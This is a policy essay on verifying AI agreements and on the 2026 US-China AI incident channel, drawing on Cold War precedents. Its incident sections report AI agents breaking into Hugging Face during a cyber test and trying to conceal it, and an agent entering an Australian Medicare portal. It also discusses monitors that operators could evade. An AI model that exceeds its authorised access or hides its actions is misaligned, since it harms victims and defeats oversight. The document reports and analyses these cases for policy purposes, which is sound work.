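AI companies would almost certainly not give a rival state's inspectors the access an employee has. Anthropic kept METR's evidence from the public partly to keep it from other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company that worries about local competitors will not give that access to a Chinese official. Even friendly governments get little access. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the commentator tomsmilton claims that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

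A rival might instead run a test without seeing the model. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The parties inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them, and each saw only the result. The developer wants to hide its model, and the tester wants to hide its questions. The questions need hiding because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge, and because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

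The demonstration relied on confidential computing, which uses protections built into certain processors. Harack thinks these protections are good enough for commercial secrets but would not rely on them against the United States or China. For states he suggests a neutral data centre, which does not exist today, that both sides would build and guard. Tests would run there on data that neither side could take away.

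Until one does, a third party that both governments trust would be a more practical observer, much as NATO wanted neutral aircraft for inspections in 1986. Finished models are easier to examine. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, any foreign institute can test it without an invitation. Several Chinese companies publish their weights, so American testers can already examine some Chinese models more closely than Chinese testers can examine the leading American ones.

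### Finding the data centres

Satellite imagery remains the simplest check a state can carry out alone, and it works well on large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

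Electricity records are no better for identifying small sites, and a foreign state needs the utility's cooperation to get them. Even a steady load of 10 MW could come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

At 40% utilization, 10,000 chips would take 29 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and satellites would probably find the building that housed them. A thousand chips would take about nine and a half months, but satellites would probably miss their building. Matching the 42-day run would take them more than eleven years. Satellites could therefore help verify compliance with a threshold around 10^26 FLOP fairly well, but would do so poorly for one at 10^24.

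These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and they estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for. They are more hopeful about tracking new chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory these processors need, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Their 10 MW figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

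### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors visiting a declared data centre can count chips, read power meters and compare both with the notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today, but notes that their main weakness is that they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. The highest level of assurance in one well-known auditing scheme combines short-notice visits with constant monitoring for deception, which its designers say is not yet feasible.

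To learn what the chips have computed, inspectors need other evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent sources of it:

- security features inside the chips, which log what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
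- ordinary intelligence work

The last three need no new technology, so states could start with them. Their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. The first three will remain open to evasion until researchers solve many problems. For example, nobody has shown how to prove from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work, or built the tamper-proof enclosures that the sensors would need.

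Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about how soon verification could work. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chip, they think, might take only months to design and install. But they expect that little could be verified about AI in weapons, even after five years.

The technical work of 2026 is promising but small in scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one chip and recorded 23 hours of current. He fitted a statistical model to the current recorded during permitted work (idling and answering requests), then used it to flag any five-second stretch that looked different. The model caught at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways that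 were new to the model. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That is an impressive result for one chip and a very small model. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need far fewer false alarms per chip or some way to combine the alarms. Kimpson did not test reinforcement learning or an operator who adapts to the detector. The monitor may also be useless if the first recordings are incomplete or the operator corrupts them, and in some cases the inspectors might not notice. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, on the rival's own hardware.

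Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would watch the building's connections to the outside instead. Their device would compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors would keep the hashes, pick some at random later, and ask the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

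1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record 96% of the time, however much data the site handles. Random sampling therefore works far better here than it would have with three inspections a year in Europe. It works badly against rare cheating, because if only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks will find a false record about 0.3% of the time.

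The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their plan assumes that someone else guards the building against hidden connections, repeats the declared computations to see whether they match, and looks for undeclared sites. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not directly stop the work itself.

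This evidence seems to support Baker and colleagues' caution more than the hope of a working system within months, although no government has yet made the effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind. A notification agreement can also work with weaker checks than a ban. A state that breaks a ban may gain a lasting lead, while one that sends a false notice gains only some secrecy, so a moderate chance of exposure may be enough to deter false notices.

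### Thirty-six hours and closed doors

The Stockholm timetable would work poorly for AI. A host could not easily hide 300 tanks in the 36 hours before inspectors entered the country, but an operator can stop a training run in minutes and switch the chips to ordinary work. Inspectors who arrived 36 hours later would find the right number of chips, all doing that work. They could catch a false statement about hardware, but to catch one about use they would need sensor records or hashes made before anyone requested the visit. A challenge inspection for AI would therefore mainly give inspectors access to those records.

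The inspection quota would also need to grow. A 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide is probably too low, and a large share of these centres have nothing to do with frontier AI. A quota of three visits a year to each country would cover very few of them.

The rule on closed sites is harder to apply to AI, because everything of interest happens inside a building. The Vienna Document's visits to military bases are therefore a closer precedent than the inspections of 1986. Governments could still borrow Stockholm's principle that places where notifiable activities can happen may not be off limits. Any hall with more than an agreed number of chips would be open to inspection, but human inspectors could not view code, data or model weights. Harack points out that people remember what they see, whereas both sides can inspect a program beforehand to make sure it passes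 on only the agreed result.

Inspectors could also be stationed permanently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes placing full-time auditors from an international authority inside the riskiest organisations, with AI tools that screen code and report only violations. These auditors could not miss a training run by arriving late. They would also learn far more than a CSCE inspection team of four officers, which makes them even harder for a government to accept. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect, since a state could close any site to inspectors by declaring it a defence installation. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, so that inspection remains possible later.

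### The measures compared

| CSCE measure | AI counterpart | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops or tanks as the unit | Total training compute, or chips at a site | Usable now | Outsiders can estimate chips but not compute |
| Threshold of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | A figure such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP | Usable now | Loses its value as methods improve |
| 42 days' notice | Notice of large runs between governments | Possible now; the EU has a domestic version | Rivals cannot confirm purpose or use |
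| Zone as far as the Urals | Chips that a party's companies own or rent anywhere | Partly possible | Chips without a known owner, and hosts outside the agreement |
| Annual calendar | Yearly list of new data centres and planned runs | Possible for data centres | Plans for runs change at short notice |
| Limits on the largest exercises | No very large run outside the calendar | Proposal only | A hidden breach is hard to detect |
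| Compulsory observers | Embedded evaluators | In use at two American companies | Hosts set the terms, and rivals stay out |
| On-site inspection | Visits to count chips and read meters | Possible now | Shows hardware, not past use |
| Inspectors' own maps and cameras | Current sensors and hashes of data traffic | One small prototype and one design | Untested at scale and against a determined state |
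| Closed installations | Open halls, with code and weights tested unseen | Demonstrated between friendly parties | May not withstand a major power's attack |
| National technical means | Satellites and electricity data | Works above about 10 MW | Small or deliberately hidden sites |

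## What have the United States and China agreed on AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The published commitment is one sentence long. Neither government has published what counts as an incident, how soon a warning must follow, who sends and receives it, what it should contain, or what either side must do afterwards. Even with a well-designed channel, warnings might arrive late, because companies own most of the relevant systems and a government may have to wait for a company to report an incident before it can warn the other government.

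### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments took up the subject when Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. China then confirmed that there would be formal talks on governing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, however, describes the dialogue as discussed in May but not yet formalised. American and Chinese officials had met about AI once before, in Geneva in 2024, but the meeting stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts this time, and that both sides stick to a modest exchange of technical practice and leave export controls alone.

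US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trade negotiators have the advantage of meeting often. But the AI talks may now depend on the state of the trade relationship, and neither man runs the offices that would investigate a cyberattack.

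On 20 September, after meeting He in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. His announcement came twelve days after three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, a charge that China called groundless.

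The first session of the dialogue took place during that week's trade talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two sides had just held it. Some later reports call the November talks the first, but the White House called them the "next exchange". The White House announced the incident channel late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, and China confirmed it the next day.

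Bessent gave a few more details in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He spoke of a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to "serious" incidents, and said he expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. The purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

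Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked for an hour, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's report mentions neither the incident channel nor the AI dialogue session that China had promised for that month.

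The American side announced more, but only orally. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. It goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but would be easier to disown.

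The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The leaders expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Two versions of one sentence

The White House published the American version at 11:30 p.m. on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI in full. The Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

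| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

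The White House claimed that both countries had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's text does not use the new term. A Chinese spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Trump administration uses the two terms for the same thing, so the difference is probably harmless for now. It could matter in a dispute, because a government that did not want to report an accident could argue that the system involved was not "super".

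In both 2026 texts, the United States and China agreed to "establish" a channel but did not promise to use it. Even the Helsinki Final Act said that states "will" notify major manoeuvres, but the 2026 texts have no equivalent for incidents. A government that said nothing about a serious incident would not break any published commitment.

The Chinese statement also says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This is a separate arrangement, and neither government has explained which of the two arrangements would be used to report an accident with a military AI system.

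### What analysts expect the channel to cover

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be grave enough for the channel and what notices the two sides would give. Bessent has since described the incidents as "serious". According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he also said future talks could cover protocols for autonomous agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

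Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown caused by an accidental AI-driven cyberattack.

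Triolo's trigger depends on what the agent did, which the developer can establish from its own records, but it would produce many alerts about intrusions that hurt nobody. Chan's would produce few alerts because it depends on the damage, but someone would have to assess that damage first, and the victim usually knows more about it than the developer does. Triolo's is probably better for preventing misunderstandings, since a government that finds a foreign intruder in its systems will want an explanation even if the intruder hasn't yet done any damage.

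Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Deliberate attacks are harder to handle through a warning channel because a state will not give notice of its own attack. It could use the channel to deny responsibility for someone else's attack, but the other side would then have to decide whether to believe it.

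Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. An alert has to reach the officials who would otherwise react to the event itself. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September summit produced, because the United States leads in AI and China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

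Chinese and Singaporean analysts were divided in much the same way. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the mechanism did not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He wanted named contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore called it an easy confidence-building measure, but wondered whether anyone would use it and noted that companies had no part in it. Experience with older hotlines gives some support to his doubt about use, since American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

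A more detailed think-tank proposal was available before the September agreement. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends that the two governments agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident together afterwards. The agreement provides for an exchange of views and, in a single phrase, a channel, but it contains no shared definitions and no provision for reviewing incidents.

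### What three older agreements fixed

The United States and the Soviet Union settled many of these points in the short agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that they signed on 30 September 1971. Each side had to notify the other immediately of:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon
- unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems
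- signs of interference with those systems or with the communications that served them

All three duties applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The parties were to send urgent messages mainly over the 1963 hotline. The state whose weapon was involved also had to try immediately to make it harmless or destroy it. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information.

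The second and third triggers are the interesting ones for AI because they bind a state that did not cause the incident. A government that sees something strange on its screens must contact the other government before it acts. An equivalent today would require a government to contact the other about an unexplained AI-driven attack without waiting to learn who was behind it.

Precise triggers also exclude some incidents. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the 1971 agreement did not oblige Moscow to tell Washington, because it applied to weapons, not power stations. That September, governments adopted a separate convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

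The Vienna Document has a looser clause on "hazardous incidents of a military nature", meant to prevent misunderstandings and limit the effects on other countries. Each state names a contact point, and all the others receive the list. A state whose forces are involved in an incident "should" pass on the information it has "in an expeditious manner". Any affected state can ask for clarification and is entitled to a prompt response. The clause does not define "hazardous" or set a deadline in hours.

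The same document's procedure on unusual military activities, which Ukraine used before the Russian invasion, begins instead with a question from the worried state. The reply is due within 48 hours, and any meeting that follows must take place within another 48 hours.

| | 1971 agreement | Hazardous incidents | Unusual activities | AI channel, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible nuclear detonation, unidentified objects or interference, if there is a risk of nuclear war | A dangerous military incident, undefined | Unscheduled, militarily significant activity away from normal bases | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
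| Who speaks first | The state responsible, or the one that detects something | The state whose forces are involved, or a state affected | The worried state | Not stated |
| Deadline | Immediately | "Expeditious" | 48 hours to reply | None |
| Route | Mainly the hotline | Named contact points | The states' communications network | A "communication channel" |
| Contents | Not itemised | The information available | Answers to the questions asked | Not stated |
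| Duties afterwards | Make the weapon harmless | A prompt response to questions | A meeting on request | None |

None of the three is complete, and the hazardous-incident clause may prove hardly stricter than the AI channel. But each has a trigger and some indication of which state must speak first. The hazardous-incident clause is in some ways the best fit, because it applies even without a risk of war and a state need share only the information it has at the time, which may be very little in the first days after an AI incident.

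### How a government finds out

The two governments that signed the 1971 agreement owned the weapons it covered. An army that loses control of a missile reports to its own ministry, usually within minutes, but a company that loses control of an AI agent may not report it to anyone. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on the threshold for telling each other.

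Before a government warns another country about an AI incident, the company has to notice the incident, trace it to its own system and report it to the government, which then has to decide to send the warning. Each step adds delay, and a hotline speeds up only the message itself, which takes minutes anyway. Laws can make companies report sooner, but in the United States the main reporting requirements come from state laws.

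| Jurisdiction | Who must report to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | January 2027 |
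| European Union | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | August 2025 |
| China | Operators of computer networks, to cyberspace or other authorities | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator | November 2025 |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage. The last category, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, except in a test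 designed to provoke such deception. The state may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither law requires anyone to notify a foreign government, which would be the federal government's responsibility anyway.

The European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to their effects. A developer that has signed it must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Reports go to the EU, which is not a party to the channel between the United States and China.

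China's deadlines are much shorter, but they come from general rules on cybersecurity incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have an hour to report anything above the lowest of four grades of severity, central government bodies have two hours, and most others have four. The rules are written for operators whose own networks or data have been harmed. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it quickly, but it is much less clear that a Chinese AI company would have to report its agent breaking into a hospital's network abroad, since the company's own network might be unharmed.

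The American laws apply mainly to developers and set a high threshold for harm, while the Chinese rules apply mainly to victims. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a system in the United States, or an American one did so in China, the rules of the agent's home country might not cover the intrusion.

### The Hugging Face breach in July

Two events in 2026 suggest how the channel might have worked, although both happened before it was agreed. In the first, hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models and data, during a test of their cyber abilities, and tried to hide what they had done. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage, both from August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible,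 and then moved to contain them. Axios reported in August that OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would have had to warn Beijing even though attacker and victim were both American, because the agents had entered a website in one of the two countries without permission. Chan's trigger probably would not have required a warning, since no hospital closed and nobody reported comparable damage. China would have had some reason to want one either way, because Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face.

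The more dangerous case is easy to construct. Suppose that the same agents had attacked a Chinese platform on the same dates, and that the Chinese operator had noticed on the last day. Counting OpenAI's discovery as 20 July, and assuming that each rule applied, the deadlines would have been these:

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 13 July | The Chinese operator reports the attack to its authorities within hours |
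| 15 July | Washington owes Beijing an answer, if Beijing asks at once under a 48-hour rule like the Vienna Document's |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | OpenAI must report under New York's 72-hour rule |
| 25 July | OpenAI must report under the European code's five-day rule |
| 4 August | OpenAI must report under California's 15-day rule |

For a week, Beijing would have known that American machines were attacking a Chinese company, and Washington could not have explained why, because OpenAI did not know. An honest reply on 15 July would have been "we are looking into it", but a government responsible for the attack would have written the same thing. The channel could still have helped a little, because American officials could have started asking companies on 13 July, using technical details from the victim, and OpenAI might then have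 identified its agents sooner. Beijing would have had to share evidence with the country it suspected. Triolo had this kind of exchange in mind when he said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The legal deadlines may not have applied. New York's law was not yet in force. California's may not have covered the incident, because no one had died or been injured and OpenAI could have argued that the agents' concealment took place within a test. That argument is open to challenge, since the exception covers only tests meant to provoke deception and this one was meant to measure hacking. But a company's lawyers could have spent much of the 15 days on the question.

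### Twelve weeks in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not receive a report of this until 10 September, 84 days later. The United States and Australia are close allies whose governments can easily phone each other, so the lack of a hotline did not cause the delay.

The delay must have arisen in an earlier step, before any government could warn another. If OpenAI did not notice the access until late August, the fault lay mainly in its monitoring. If it noticed in June, either its decision to stay silent or the lack of a rule requiring disclosure was at fault. A company required to report within 15 days of discovery could have waited until 10 September only if it had discovered the access on or after 26 August.

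The channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it. OpenAI would have had to tell Australia directly, or tell American officials who then told Australia. The Vienna Document's clause on hazardous incidents is better suited to this situation because it lets any participating state affected by an incident ask for clarification, but no such agreement exists for AI. China also had no obvious claim to a warning about an Australian health portal, unless the channel covers every serious incident with a frontier model, wherever it happens.

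With a Chinese health portal in place of the Australian one, the case becomes a test of whether a government would use the channel when silence was an option. Suppose that Washington learns of the intrusion and Beijing has not noticed. Let *d* be the chance that Beijing will find the intrusion and trace it on its own, *M* the damage if it then takes the intrusion for espionage, and *C* the cost of admitting it, in embarrassment, claims for compensation and technical details given away. Leaving aside any promise it has made, Washington gains from sending the alert only if

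*d* × *M* > *C*

A nuclear detonation is almost impossible to hide, so in 1971 *d* was close to 1 and each side had a selfish reason to explain itself at once. A quiet intrusion is easier to hide. If *M* is 10 and *C* is 3 (figures chosen only for illustration), a government that puts the chance of discovery at 90% should send the alert, and one that puts it at 20% should not.

A firm duty to notify would change this somewhat by raising *M*, because a government caught hiding an incident would also have broken a commitment. At 20%, *M* would have to exceed 15 before disclosure became the better choice. The published September texts contain no such duty, so the two governments will most likely use the channel to report incidents that the other side has already noticed.

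## Where does the comparison with Cold War Europe break down?

The comparison is weakest on what the rivals want. By 1975 both blocs could live with the military line that divided Europe, whereas the American government wants to stay ahead in AI and the Chinese government does not accept staying behind. Better design can do least about this competition. It can do more about four other differences, listed from hardest to easiest to address: inspectors of AI systems could copy what they see, no neutral countries have a seat at the talks, governments may trust a notice too much, and companies own most of the systems.

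### Rivals that want a lead

The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, which is one reason Brezhnev badly wanted the Final Act. NATO had no plan to move those borders by force, so both sides welcomed confirmation that an exercise was only an exercise and nothing would change. In AI, each new model shifts the rivals' positions, and accurate news of the other side's progress can be alarming.

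In a June speech in New York, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also argued that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, so the United States had to stay ahead, according to a Chinese news report (观察者网, 2026, *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*). The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said again, "We must stay ahead," and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (both quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

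In Jervis's Stag Hunt, each side does best when both show restraint. If Trump is right that the winner takes everything, each side would do better by leading alone, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Bessent also described the lead as a defence, saying that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models and that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Yet OpenAI's agents carried out the summer's best-known intrusions, at Hugging Face and in Australia. Relying on a lead for protection also creates a security dilemma, since Beijing has no reason to regard an American lead as defensive.

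Chinese officials talk less about winning than about being held back. In September three US agencies accused Chinese companies of "distillation", training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies said this had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that Washington wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". It also argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). That may well be true, but it does not rebut the charge that Chinese companies used proxies to get round the terms of service.

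The US Commerce Department issued a new chip rule on 16 November, just as Trump began his trip to China, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule curbs China's renting of computing power abroad and requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). A Chinese spokesman called the rule coercion and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures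 but also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

US export controls on chips create a problem that the CSCE never had. Washington would learn from a Stockholm-style notice how many chips a Chinese company was using and in which data centre. The Commerce Department could use that information to cut off China's chip supply, whereas NATO could not use a Soviet notice to take away the tanks it listed. Washington could promise not to use notices in this way, but its officials would still know what they had read. Beijing is therefore unlikely to declare its computing power while the controls last.

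The best reply is that rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents whatever else they want. Bessent made this argument himself when he said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". History supports him, since the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to build missiles when they agreed on the hotline in 1963 and on notice of nuclear accidents in 1971, and neither agreement required them to give up a lead.

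But the shared interest may produce little agreement between the two governments. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that he expects deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces a rethink. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but considers an arms control treaty very unlikely. If Chan is right about Trump, American willingness to talk could shrink as China catches up, when a misunderstanding might be most dangerous.

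### Inspectors who could take the secret home

Inspecting an AI model can give a rival the technology being inspected, a risk that did not arise when officers counted tanks in Byelorussia. An inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, and one who learns how a company trained it may save his own country months of work.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this kind of problem stops rivals from making deals that would benefit both. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

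In their model, one state could secretly build a new weapon while the other watches. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, monitoring is good enough to deter the secret effort if

[*w* + *t*(1 − *w*)] × *S* ≥ *w* × *G* − *k*

Here *w* is the chance that the effort succeeds within a given period, after which everyone can see the weapon, and *t* is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit from the deal that a cheater would lose, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *w* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, *t* must be at least 44% to deter cheating. If satellites alone provide only a 20% chance of detection, the states need inspectors, and the deal depends on what else those inspectors would learn. If *G* is 30 instead, *t* only has to be 11%, and satellites are enough.

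The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could count them. Limits on aircraft did require inspections, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused those inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it did not want France to see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A satellite can find a large data centre as easily as a spy could find a battleship, but the work inside can switch from civilian to military use even faster than an aircraft factory could.

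According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service before the 2003 war even though he no longer had weapons programmes to hide. Those sites held the secrets of his personal protection, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt.

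The CSCE measures worked partly because a state that was complying had little reason to refuse inspectors, so a refusal was a warning sign. AI companies have strong reasons to refuse a rival's inspectors even when they are complying. If Anthropic or DeepSeek refused, the rival would learn almost nothing about whether the company was breaking an agreement.

The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is to limit access, as the Stockholm agreement did by letting states close some installations to inspectors. The INF Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent because it let inspectors near secret technology. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. American negotiators later proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor at the exit. The sensor showed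 whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

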